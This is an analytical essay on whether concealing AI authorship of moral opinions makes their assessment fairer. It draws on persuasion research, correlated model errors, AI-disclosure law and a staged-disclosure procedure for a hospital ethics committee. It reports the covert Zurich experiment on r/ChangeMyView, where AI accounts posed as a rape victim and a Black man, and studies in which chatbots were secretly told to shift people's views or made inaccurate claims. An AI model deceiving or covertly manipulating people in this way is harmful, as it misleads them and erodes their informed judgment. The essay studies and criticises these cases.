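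A trained classifier can use patterns that a person would miss, so rewriting a text might hide its source from human judges even if software can still identify it. Rewriting does hide human authors to some extent. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) tried to match anonymous reviews to the reviewers' own papers, choosing among a median of 414 candidates. Their system put the right paper in its top ten 63% of the time. That fell to 50% after a model heavily paraphrased the reviews, still far above the 5% expected by chance. The paraphrasing removed more than half of the information that came from style but almost none of what came from content. In experiments by Desai and colleagues, paraphrasing cut the identification rate for a small set of private reviews from about 41% to 15%, but hardly protected well-known fiction writers.

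The more thoroughly an editor rewrites an argument, the greater the risk of changing it. For example, an editor might shorten "It was probably wrong to tell her, unless she had already guessed" to "It was wrong to tell her." The new sentence is easier to read, but it makes a stronger claim and drops an exception that could decide the case. Wang and Luo report that their paraphrases were over 0.99 similar to the originals, but their measure compares the general content of scientific texts, and a missing "probably" would barely affect it.

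Such changes may not affect both sides equally. If human writers mention limits and drawbacks more often, as Rajendhran and colleagues found, an editor who cuts qualifications will weaken the human argument more. A model asked to rewrite both texts may also leave the AI text nearly unchanged but alter the human text a lot. If judges are supposed to assess how clearly each writer explains a verdict, rewriting also removes part of what they should be judging.

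An organiser can check whether rewriting has damaged the texts by asking the human author, or an independent reader, to compare each rewritten text with the original and reject any version that adds, drops or strengthens a claim. A second group of judges could then rate the original texts, also without labels. If the gap between the human and AI ratings differs between the two groups, the rewriting may have removed a cue or changed an argument, so the check for changed claims has to come first.

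## Would hiding that an AI wrote a moral verdict make its assessment fairer?

If an organiser can make human and AI texts look alike without changing their claims, judges can read moral verdicts without knowing which ones an AI wrote. But they may also lose information they need.

Suppose a patient's family has asked her doctors not to tell her that she is dying. The hospital's ethics committee collects written opinions on whether the doctors would be wrong to agree. People wrote some of the opinions, and language models wrote the others.

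### The case for hiding the source

One opinion includes the fact that the patient asked last month to hear any bad news herself. This is a reason to tell her, whoever noticed it. A committee member who discounts this reason because a machine wrote the opinion makes the committee's decision worse. Another member may make the opposite mistake and accept a model's weak argument because the model is good at mathematics. Hiding the source prevents both mistakes, so the hospital doesn't need to know which is more common.

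Naming an AI as the source of moral advice can lower people's opinion of the adviser while raising their opinion of the advice. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people advice on the footbridge dilemma. ChatGPT had written all of it, but some participants read that it came from a moral adviser. When the advice included an argument, people who followed it rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower than the adviser's (2.8 against 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 6), but found the advice more plausible under ChatGPT's name (4.3 against 3.8).

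Identically worded advice should be equally plausible whoever gives it, even though an adviser's authority can reasonably depend on who the adviser is. People may have given the chatbot extra credit because they expected little of it. But the comparison is imperfect because it leaves out everyone who rejected the advice, and different kinds of people may have followed it under each name.

No adviser has a checkable record of correct moral verdicts, so the reasons given may be the best evidence available, which also favours blinding. But blinding improves accuracy only if readers would otherwise give the source more than twice the weight it deserves, or mistake a reason for doubt for a reason for trust, or vice versa, and nobody knows how much weight the source of a moral verdict deserves.

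### Can readers resist a persuasive text?

Blinding works best when readers can tell good reasons from bad ones. They may miss the flaws in text from a model trained to please its users or told to persuade them.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models discussed political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive setups, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all setups, the average was about 6 checkable claims per conversation, with 16% inaccurate.

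The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Still, few readers would check 22 claims, and a blind reader has no warning that the author tends to get facts wrong.

Language models can now be more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 leading competitive debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues beforehand. The debaters shifted people's opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

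Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. An organiser who sets one length for all opinions may remove much of the AI's advantage without revealing which texts it wrote. Written opinions are also less persuasive than conversations. In the 2025 study, talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model.

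Most of this evidence concerns politics, but chatbots can change moral judgments too. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how wrong certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. The participants then discussed eight of the acts with chatbots. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to change the person's rating of four of them. Average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 for acts that people had first rated below the middle of the nine-point scale, and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 for acts first rated above it. The changes lasted at least two weeks.

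Extreme ratings often drift toward the middle when people rate something again, which would look much like persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, because participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likable and convincing. That is indirect evidence, since a person can notice an attempt to persuade them and still find it convincing.

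Knowing they were talking to a chatbot didn't protect these participants. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether a more informative notice would. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot promoting a policy. Opinions moved 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. They moved only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal that it was trying to persuade them.

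At least 98% of people in every group of the first comparison recognised that they were talking to an AI, so it doesn't test blinding. But *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* also found that an AI label made no difference to how persuasive written messages were, and nearly all of its participants believed the label they saw.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a general warning that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present only one side. Such warnings reduced the chatbot's effect on participants' opinions by about half, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference.

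Together, these results suggest that knowing an author's aim helps readers more than knowing whether the author is a machine. The hospital could tell its committee that one opinion was written on instructions to defend the family's request, without revealing whether a person or a model wrote it.

But a warning that makes readers harder to persuade may weaken good arguments as much as bad ones, leaving their judgment no better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that disclosing the chatbot's aim reduced persuasion for all 60 policies they tested. Perhaps readers became more resistant to every argument rather than better at spotting weak ones. The evidence for this is limited, because the statistical method pulled the estimates for different policies toward each other.

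### The adviser's record and the developer's interests

An adviser's record may show how it would have judged a slightly different account of the same case. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models by retelling moral conflicts in different ways. Superficial changes had relatively little effect, but the models' judgments were very sensitive to whose point of view the story took. How the researchers asked for a verdict could also affect whether a model blamed the narrator.

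A model that read the family's account might have reached a different verdict after reading the patient's. The committee would want to know this, but could not learn it from the written opinion. People may also side with whoever tells the story, but researchers can test a model for this bias much more easily, by giving it thousands of versions of the story in fresh sessions. If someone has run such tests, knowing which model wrote a verdict can be quite informative. The label "AI-generated" is much less useful, because models differ and developers update them.

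Developers' choices can also affect what users believe is right. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from consequences. After 124 people had each discussed twenty dilemmas with one of the versions, their judgments leaned further toward that version's principles. Much of the difference remained two weeks later. Participants answered the same dilemmas each time, so some may have repeated answers they remembered.

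Lyu and colleagues ask who should choose the principles that models follow, and Teng and colleagues worry that commercial interests will influence the choice. A reader has good reason to ask who owns a model when its verdict affects the owner. If a company sells companion chatbots, its model's verdict on selling them to lonely teenagers deserves the same suspicion as an employee's. The organiser of a blind evaluation can disclose such a conflict of interest without naming the author, although the disclosure may be enough to identify the author.

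Accountability is another reason to identify the source. If the committee follows a doctor's bad advice, the doctor may have to explain it to the patient and could lose her licence, but nobody can discipline a language model this way. This is a good reason not to let a model decide the case. The committee can still read a model's opinion, though, and take responsibility for the decision, as a newspaper's editor does for an unsigned editorial.

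### When ten opinions count as one

The committee may also miscount how many independent opinions it has. Suppose ten unsigned texts all conclude that it would be wrong to keep the diagnosis from the patient. If one model wrote them all, they may share the same mistake, as could the two unsigned drug papers from one laboratory.

To measure how much the overlap matters, treat each opinion as an estimate with some error. If there are n opinions, each error has variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then

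variance of the average = (σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For independent opinions, ρ is zero and the variance is σ² / n. The correlated opinions are therefore worth a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With ten opinions and a correlation of 0.8, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2.

| Number of opinions | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
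| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Collecting more opinions from the same source soon stops helping, because opinions with correlation ρ can never count as more than 1/ρ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, even a million opinions would count as only 1.25 independent ones.

A blind reader who counts all ten opinions as independent can become far too confident. Suppose one opinion would double the odds that hiding the diagnosis is wrong. Ten independent opinions would multiply the odds by 1,024, but ten opinions worth only 1.2 independent ones would multiply them by about 2.3.

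The correlation of 0.8 is only an example. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model, whereas independent judges of the same ability should have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. By a similar measure, ten human judges were equivalent to about four to six independent ones.

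Choosing models from different companies helped little. The correlation was about 0.44 between two models from the same company and 0.39 between two from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model. More accurate models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

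All these tests had answer keys. Without one for moral verdicts, researchers can measure whether models agree but not whether they share errors, since models that agree could all be right. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that models from four companies had very similar moral priorities. They usually put care and fairness first and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared three leading models with human judges on 500 moral questions. The models matched the human majority about 88% of the time and agreed with one another slightly more than the humans did. Reasons differed more than verdicts. When a person or model judged an act wrong, they also chose the principles it violated, such as honesty or keeping promises. On a scale from 0 to 1, two models' choices overlapped by 0.69, two people's by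 0.42, and a person's and a model's by 0.35. A committee that reads ten AI opinions may therefore see a narrower range of reasons than ten people would give, even if the verdicts are the same.

If the hospital labelled all ten texts as AI-generated, the committee still wouldn't know whether one model or ten had written them. The hospital could instead mark which opinions came from the same source, without naming it. It should do the same for ten doctors who all trained under one teacher. Double-counting also matters less if committee members weigh reasons instead of counting verdicts, since reading the same reason ten times gives them only one reason.

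### The secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. Users post an opinion for others to challenge and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The Decoder reports that the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas.

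*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft by the researchers, describes three versions of the system. The first received only the user's post. The second also received a model's guesses about the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, based on earlier posts. The researchers trained the third on comments that had earned deltas. The three versions earned deltas for 17%, 18% and 9% of their comments, compared with 3% for human comments. The draft also reports that no user raised concerns that an AI had written the system's comments.

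These figures probably exaggerate how much better the AI argued. The system drafted 16 replies each time and posted the one a model judged best, while many human commenters may have made little effort. The researchers also left out posts that users later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 to 478. Someone who deletes a post quickly may never award a delta, so leaving these posts out could raise the success rate.

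The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Some AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the topic's importance justified this and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They also said they had checked every comment for harmful content. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

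Swissinfo reports that a university ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" beforehand and recommended telling participants as much as possible. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher but said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* later reported that Reddit was considering legal action and that the results would not be published.

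In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that research participants provide a service and have a right to know about even low risks. She accepts that researchers can sometimes proceed without consent if the risk is low, no other method would work and the knowledge is worth it, but says they must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She said research in a community also requires the consent of whoever runs it, and the Zurich team had not asked the moderators.

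This objection would apply even if every user had judged the comments perfectly. Much of it would disappear if users had agreed in advance to read some unlabelled AI comments. But we still wouldn't know whether they had judged the arguments fairly, because a delta records only that someone changed their mind, not whether the argument was good enough to justify the change.

The experiment also was not a blind evaluation, because readers in a blind evaluation know that they lack information about the source, whereas some of the Zurich accounts gave readers false information. When an account claimed to be a Black man, readers could reasonably treat what it wrote about race as evidence from experience, and even careful readers could not correct for the man's not existing.

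Readers of Retraction Watch disagreed about whether the source mattered. One asked why it should, since everyone on the forum used a pseudonym. Another argued that when an AI writes as a "single Black parent", its account may come from stereotypes rather than any parent's life. The source matters when an argument relies on the author's experience, but not when it relies only on reasons anyone can check. A pseudonymous person can also invent experience.

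### Judging arguments, following verdicts and comparing advisers

Whether the hospital should hide the source depends on what it wants the committee to do. If members only have to judge whether an argument is good, hiding the source will probably help, provided someone has checked the facts first. The hospital should also verify or remove claims of personal experience, and tell members if the author had instructions to defend one side. A member can then object that an argument ignores the patient's own wishes without knowing who wrote it.

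But hiding the source of a verdict makes the decision about whether to defer to it worse. A member who has no time to work through the reasons, or can't follow them, has to rely on the adviser. She needs to know how consistent the adviser has been, who might benefit from the verdict and whether the other opinions are independent.

Showing the source doesn't guarantee that she will use it well. In the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, 77% of people thought it right to push the stranger off the footbridge when ChatGPT recommended it without giving reasons, and 23% thought so when it advised against pushing. When the advice was attributed to a moral adviser, the figures were 78% and 19%. Adding an argument made no significant difference in either case. People seemed willing to accept almost any advice on a hard question. A hospital that wants members to use an adviser's record should therefore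 give them the results of consistency tests, not just a name.

To compare advisers, the hospital could label them Adviser A and Adviser B instead of naming them, and give committee members dozens of verdicts from each. Some cases should appear twice, told once by the family and once by the patient, so that members can see whether an adviser sides with whoever tells the story. This keeps an adviser's reputation from affecting the scores while still showing patterns that members couldn't see in a single verdict.

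Even if the blind scores were good, the hospital would still need the names before choosing an adviser. Without them, it couldn't tell who would be responsible for the next verdict, or whether a developer had changed its model since the test.

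## Can blind assessment coexist with rules that AI content be disclosed?

The hospital's ethics committee may be happy to read opinions without knowing which ones an AI wrote, but the law may require someone to tell them. Rules on disclosing AI content have taken effect in China, the European Union and California since September 2025.

### What the laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The current text (European Commission, *Article 50*) gives some duties to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and others to deployers, who use them in their work. China divides the duties similarly.

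| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, chatbots | Provider | Tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious | By the start of the first conversation |
| EU, hidden marks | Provider | Put a machine-readable mark in AI-generated text, images, audio and video | When the system produces them |
| EU, published text | Deployer | Label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | By the time each reader first sees it |
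| China | Provider, and anyone who posts the content | Add a visible label and a hidden one; declare the content when posting it | When the system produces it, and again on posting |

The EU's rule on published text lets a deployer leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text and some person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, including the facts. Academic peer review counts, but a spelling check doesn't. If an AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

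A newspaper could therefore publish an AI-written column on assisted dying without a label, provided an editor had checked it properly and the newspaper took responsibility for it. Readers could still find out who was responsible for the column without knowing who wrote it.

Companies can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code of practice published on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Its commitments include noticeable labels and tools that let people check whether an AI produced something (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Fines for breaking the law can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.

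Shortly before the rules took effect, the EU extended one deadline in an amendment published on EUR-Lex, its legal database. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the hidden marks. That extension has just ended.

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, also require online platforms to look for the hidden label and add a notice of their own. A provider may supply content without the visible label at a user's request, if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling it and the provider keeps a record of the request for at least six months. An organiser could apparently use this provision to obtain unlabelled texts for a blind panel, though anyone who later posted them online would have to declare their origin.

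California's law has had less bearing on written verdicts. When the state's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, its duties covered images, video and audio, TechInformed reports. The act's definition of a generative AI system includes systems that write text, but LexBlog points out that legislators removed the word "text" from the duties themselves. On 30 September the state passed an amendment with immediate effect. It removed the act's threshold of more than a million monthly users and rewrote the duties on detection and provenance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

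### Does a blind panel have to be told?

Under EU law, the hospital could probably withhold the labels while its committee reads. The European Commission doesn't treat text as published if only specific people in a closed group can see it, and gives documents circulated inside an organisation as an example. The chatbot rule doesn't apply either, because the members would be reading text someone else had passed on rather than dealing with the AI directly.

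The answer would change if members put questions to the AI in a live chat, because the provider would then have to ensure they knew it was an AI. Article 50 contains no exception for people who have agreed not to know. Scientific research is excluded, but only for systems that researchers develop and use solely for that purpose. The guidelines give the example of an experiment on whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. A study that used an ordinary commercial chatbot could not safely rely on the exclusion, since the company also offers the chatbot for other purposes. Even when the exclusion applies, researchers have to follow the usual ethical standards.

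Blinding and disclosure conflict most directly when the judges are members of the public. Suppose the hospital posted the ten opinions on its website and invited anyone to rate them. Whether to tell dying patients the truth is arguably a matter of public interest, so the hospital would have to label the AI-written opinions by the time each visitor first saw them. It could avoid the labels only if someone had reviewed the opinions and the hospital took editorial responsibility for them.

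The hidden watermarks needn't reveal anything to judges, who can't see them without the key. But judges may soon be able to check for them. In *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic promises a detection tool, and the code of practice commits other companies to provide one too. An organiser would have to ask judges not to paste the opinions into such a tool.

Many moral verdicts may be too short to carry a mark. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports a threshold of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), below which marking could harm the text's quality.

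Watermarks also complicate having a model rewrite every opinion in one plain style. If Claude rewrote them all, the human opinions would carry its watermark too, since the watermark is the same whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. That would help hide the source from a judge with a detection tool, but the organiser could no longer use the watermark to check where an opinion came from. The organiser should therefore keep the original texts.

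### What journals and conferences ask authors to declare

Academic publishers' rules on disclosing AI use differ in who sees the declaration. Since 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has asked authors to describe their use of AI in the cover letter and in the paper. Editors read the cover letter, but reviewers usually don't. Reviewers also see the statement in the paper, unless the journal removes it first.

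The *Science* journals adopted a rule that authors should mention AI help in the cover letter and the acknowledgements. A double-blind journal usually removes the acknowledgements before review because they can identify the authors, so under such a rule the editor would know about the AI help but reviewers would not. For its 2026 meeting, the machine-learning conference ICLR instead told authors to describe any significant use of language models in the paper itself, so reviewers who didn't know the authors' names could still learn that an AI had helped.

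Reviewers need to know about some uses of AI to do their job. If a language model classified 10,000 patient records, they have to ask how often it made mistakes. They have much less reason to know that a model corrected the authors' English, and knowing it might lower their opinion of the paper. The *Nature* journals don't require authors to declare that kind of copy-editing. A journal that wants a fuller record could ask authors to describe any AI used in their research methods in the paper itself, and to report AI help with wording on a separate form that only the editor sees until reviewers have submitted their reports.

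### The reasons for disclosure, and when they apply

The European Commission says disclosure is meant to reduce deception and manipulation, and to help people make informed decisions. With chatbots, it also wants to stop people relying on them too much. Not all of these aims require people to see a label before they start reading.

Committee members can consent to blinding if the hospital tells them in advance that AI wrote some of the opinions and that they will learn which ones after scoring them. The Reddit users in the r/ChangeMyView experiment were not given that choice. Advance notice also prevents most of the deception, as long as nobody invents a human author for an AI's text.

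Accountability requires a record of who wrote each opinion and who chose to use it, but the judges don't need to see that record while scoring. If a member learns the source after scoring but before the committee decides, she can still avoid relying on an adviser she has reason to distrust.

Unlike the committee members, the patient hasn't agreed to anything, and their consent can't stand in for hers. If an AI's opinion influences what her doctors tell her, she has her own claim to know that, even if the hospital has told the committee.

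### Learning from forensic science

Forensic scientists have faced a similar problem with timing. In 2004 FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that, once the examiners had seen Mayfield's print, they began to find features in the blurred print from Madrid that weren't there.

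Itiel Dror, a cognitive scientist, and colleagues tested how much such expectations matter in a small experiment reported in 2006. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched years earlier in a real case, and said it was the FBI's mistaken match. Four of the five changed their conclusion. The experiment had no comparison group that re-examined prints without being told this, so some of the changes may have been noise.

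An examiner can't avoid the suspect's print altogether, because the job is to compare it with the one from the crime scene. Dror and colleagues therefore proposed a fixed order in 2015, which they called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and writes down what she sees and how sure she is before looking at the suspect's print. She may revise her first analysis, but the procedure limits the changes she can make and requires her to record them. In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method to other forensic decisions. They recommended ordering information by how relevant and objective it is and how likely it is to bias the examiner.

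The order in which an evaluator sees information can matter even when the later information is useful. *Exploring Preferences for 'Blinding' One's Own Judgment* (Fath, 2020) gives the example of a teacher marking an exam with a multiple-choice part and an essay. Students who do well on one part tend to do well on the other, so the multiple-choice score is evidence about the essay. But a teacher who has seen a high score may read an unclear sentence in the essay generously. When she adds the two marks, she counts the multiple-choice score twice. She can prevent this by marking each part separately before combining the marks.

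These examples support recording a first judgment early, but they don't show that staged disclosure makes verdicts more accurate. Testing that would require comparing its results with known answers.

### A staged procedure for the hospital

The hospital could adapt the method for its committee as follows.

1. **Prepare the opinions.** Someone outside the committee, such as a records officer, holds the key that links each opinion to its source. She gives the opinions random codes, arranges for someone to check their facts and keeps the originals. She tells members that AI wrote some of the opinions, and marks any that share a source or that a writer produced on instructions to defend one side.
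2. **Record a blind verdict.** Each member reads alone. For each opinion, she scores the argument from 1 to 7, says whether she agrees with the conclusion, and gives her main reason and her confidence. She then guesses whether a person or an AI wrote it. The key holder collects these answers before the members discuss the case.
3. **Reveal the source.** The key holder tells members who or what wrote each opinion. If it was a model, she adds the results of any consistency tests and says whether its developer has an interest in the case.
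4. **Allow a reasoned revision.** A member may change any answer, but she has to write down which new fact led her to change it and why.
5. **Keep both versions.** The hospital files the blind and revised verdicts together, along with the reasons.

Suppose a member gave one opinion a 6 because it pointed out that the patient had asked to hear any bad news. Learning that a model wrote it gives her no reason to change the score. Suppose she also accepted another opinion's conclusion without fully following its reasoning. She then learns that a different model wrote it after reading only the family's account, and that this model tends to side with whoever tells the story. She can reasonably stop relying on that conclusion and say why.

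Another member might lower both scores and write only that he doesn't trust a computer's morals. The hospital shouldn't forbid this, but his colleagues can ask him what is wrong with the argument about the patient's request. If he had seen the label from the start, he might have scored the argument low without anyone, including him, noticing why.

The hospital should decide beforehand what it will use each version for. The blind scores are better for judging the arguments, and the revised answers are better for deciding whose advice to follow.

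A change between the two versions isn't necessarily due to the source, since people also change their minds on a second reading. To measure the effect of the source, a researcher could have half of a large panel score the opinions again before learning who wrote them. Then

effect of the source = change among members told the source − change among members not yet told

If the average score of an AI's opinion falls from 5.2 to 4.6 in the first group and from 5.2 to 5.0 in the second, the estimated effect is −0.6 − (−0.2), or −0.4 points. The second group would learn the source afterwards, before the panel decided anything. A committee of ten or twelve would be too small to measure an effect of this size reliably, but several hospitals could combine their results.

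### Would judges choose to blind themselves?

Research on hiring suggests that if the hospital saved itself trouble by giving everyone the key and asking them not to look, many would look. Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023), in *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*, asked people which facts about a mock job candidate they wanted to see, or wanted someone else to see, when making the decision. Every item was visible by default for some participants and hidden by default for others. The table gives the percentage who chose to show each potentially biasing item.

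| Item | For themselves, visible by default | For themselves, hidden by default | For someone else, visible by default | For someone else, hidden by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 17.6% | 19.0% | 14.7% | 5.0% |
| Gender | 30.4% | 18.0% | 22.0% | 9.0% |
| Picture | 33.6% | 26.0% | 21.6% | 14.3% |
| Name | 66.4% | 50.0% | 50.5% | 35.2% |

Participants chose names and pictures much more often than race or gender, although a name or a picture often reveals both. A separate group of 104 people with hiring experience rated a name, on average, 4.0 out of 7 for its potential to bias a decision and 2.7 for its usefulness. People may not think of a name as revealing someone's sex or race, or they may find it odd to assess a candidate without one.

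On average, hiding the items by default reduced the share who chose to see them by about 9 percentage points. People were also about 11 points less willing to show biasing items to someone else than to look themselves, perhaps because they expected others to be more easily biased. These choices were all hypothetical, and Fath and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have wanted to appear unbiased, so the share who would look in a real hiring decision could be higher.

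Fath's dissertation covers eight experiments with 5,350 people. Often, close to half of the participants chose to see potentially biasing information. Many did so even though they accepted that they shouldn't look and that the information would probably bias them. Fath suggests that the reasons include curiosity, a belief that more information is always better, and confidence in one's own objectivity. Asking people to reflect before choosing made them more likely to stay blind.

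None of the items was an AI label, so the figures can't be used to predict how many committee members would look up who wrote an opinion. But they support giving the key to someone else and hiding the source by default. The hospital could also ask members to agree to the rules weeks ahead, because Fath argues that curiosity should influence their decision less when the evaluation is far off than when it is about to begin.

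### Problems that staging cannot fix

A member who recognises an AI's style will know the source before she records her first verdict. Her guess in the second step can reveal that she knew, but can't undo the effect on her score.

Late disclosure may also fail to undo the influence of a bad argument. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people made-up scores on a judgment task, then told them the scores were false. People given high scores still rated their own ability higher than people given low scores rated theirs. Staged disclosure may also be vulnerable to the sleeper effect, in which a distrusted message regains its influence over time, because it reveals the source only after people have read the message. The committee should therefore decide soon after the reveal, and keep the source attached to each opinion in case members return to it months later.

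Members may instead cling to what they wrote first, as some reviewers at the theoretical computer science conference may have done. Requiring a written reason for each change could make this worse, because leaving a score alone takes no effort. The hospital could reduce this difference by also asking members why they kept a score.

The key holder may favour one side when she decides which test results to report and what counts as a conflict of interest. A second person can check her work, and the hospital can decide, before anyone reads the opinions, which facts to reveal.

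When a member's two verdicts differ, the record can show what changed her mind but not which verdict was right. She may have corrected a mistake or given in to a prejudice, and the committee can only examine the reason she wrote down.
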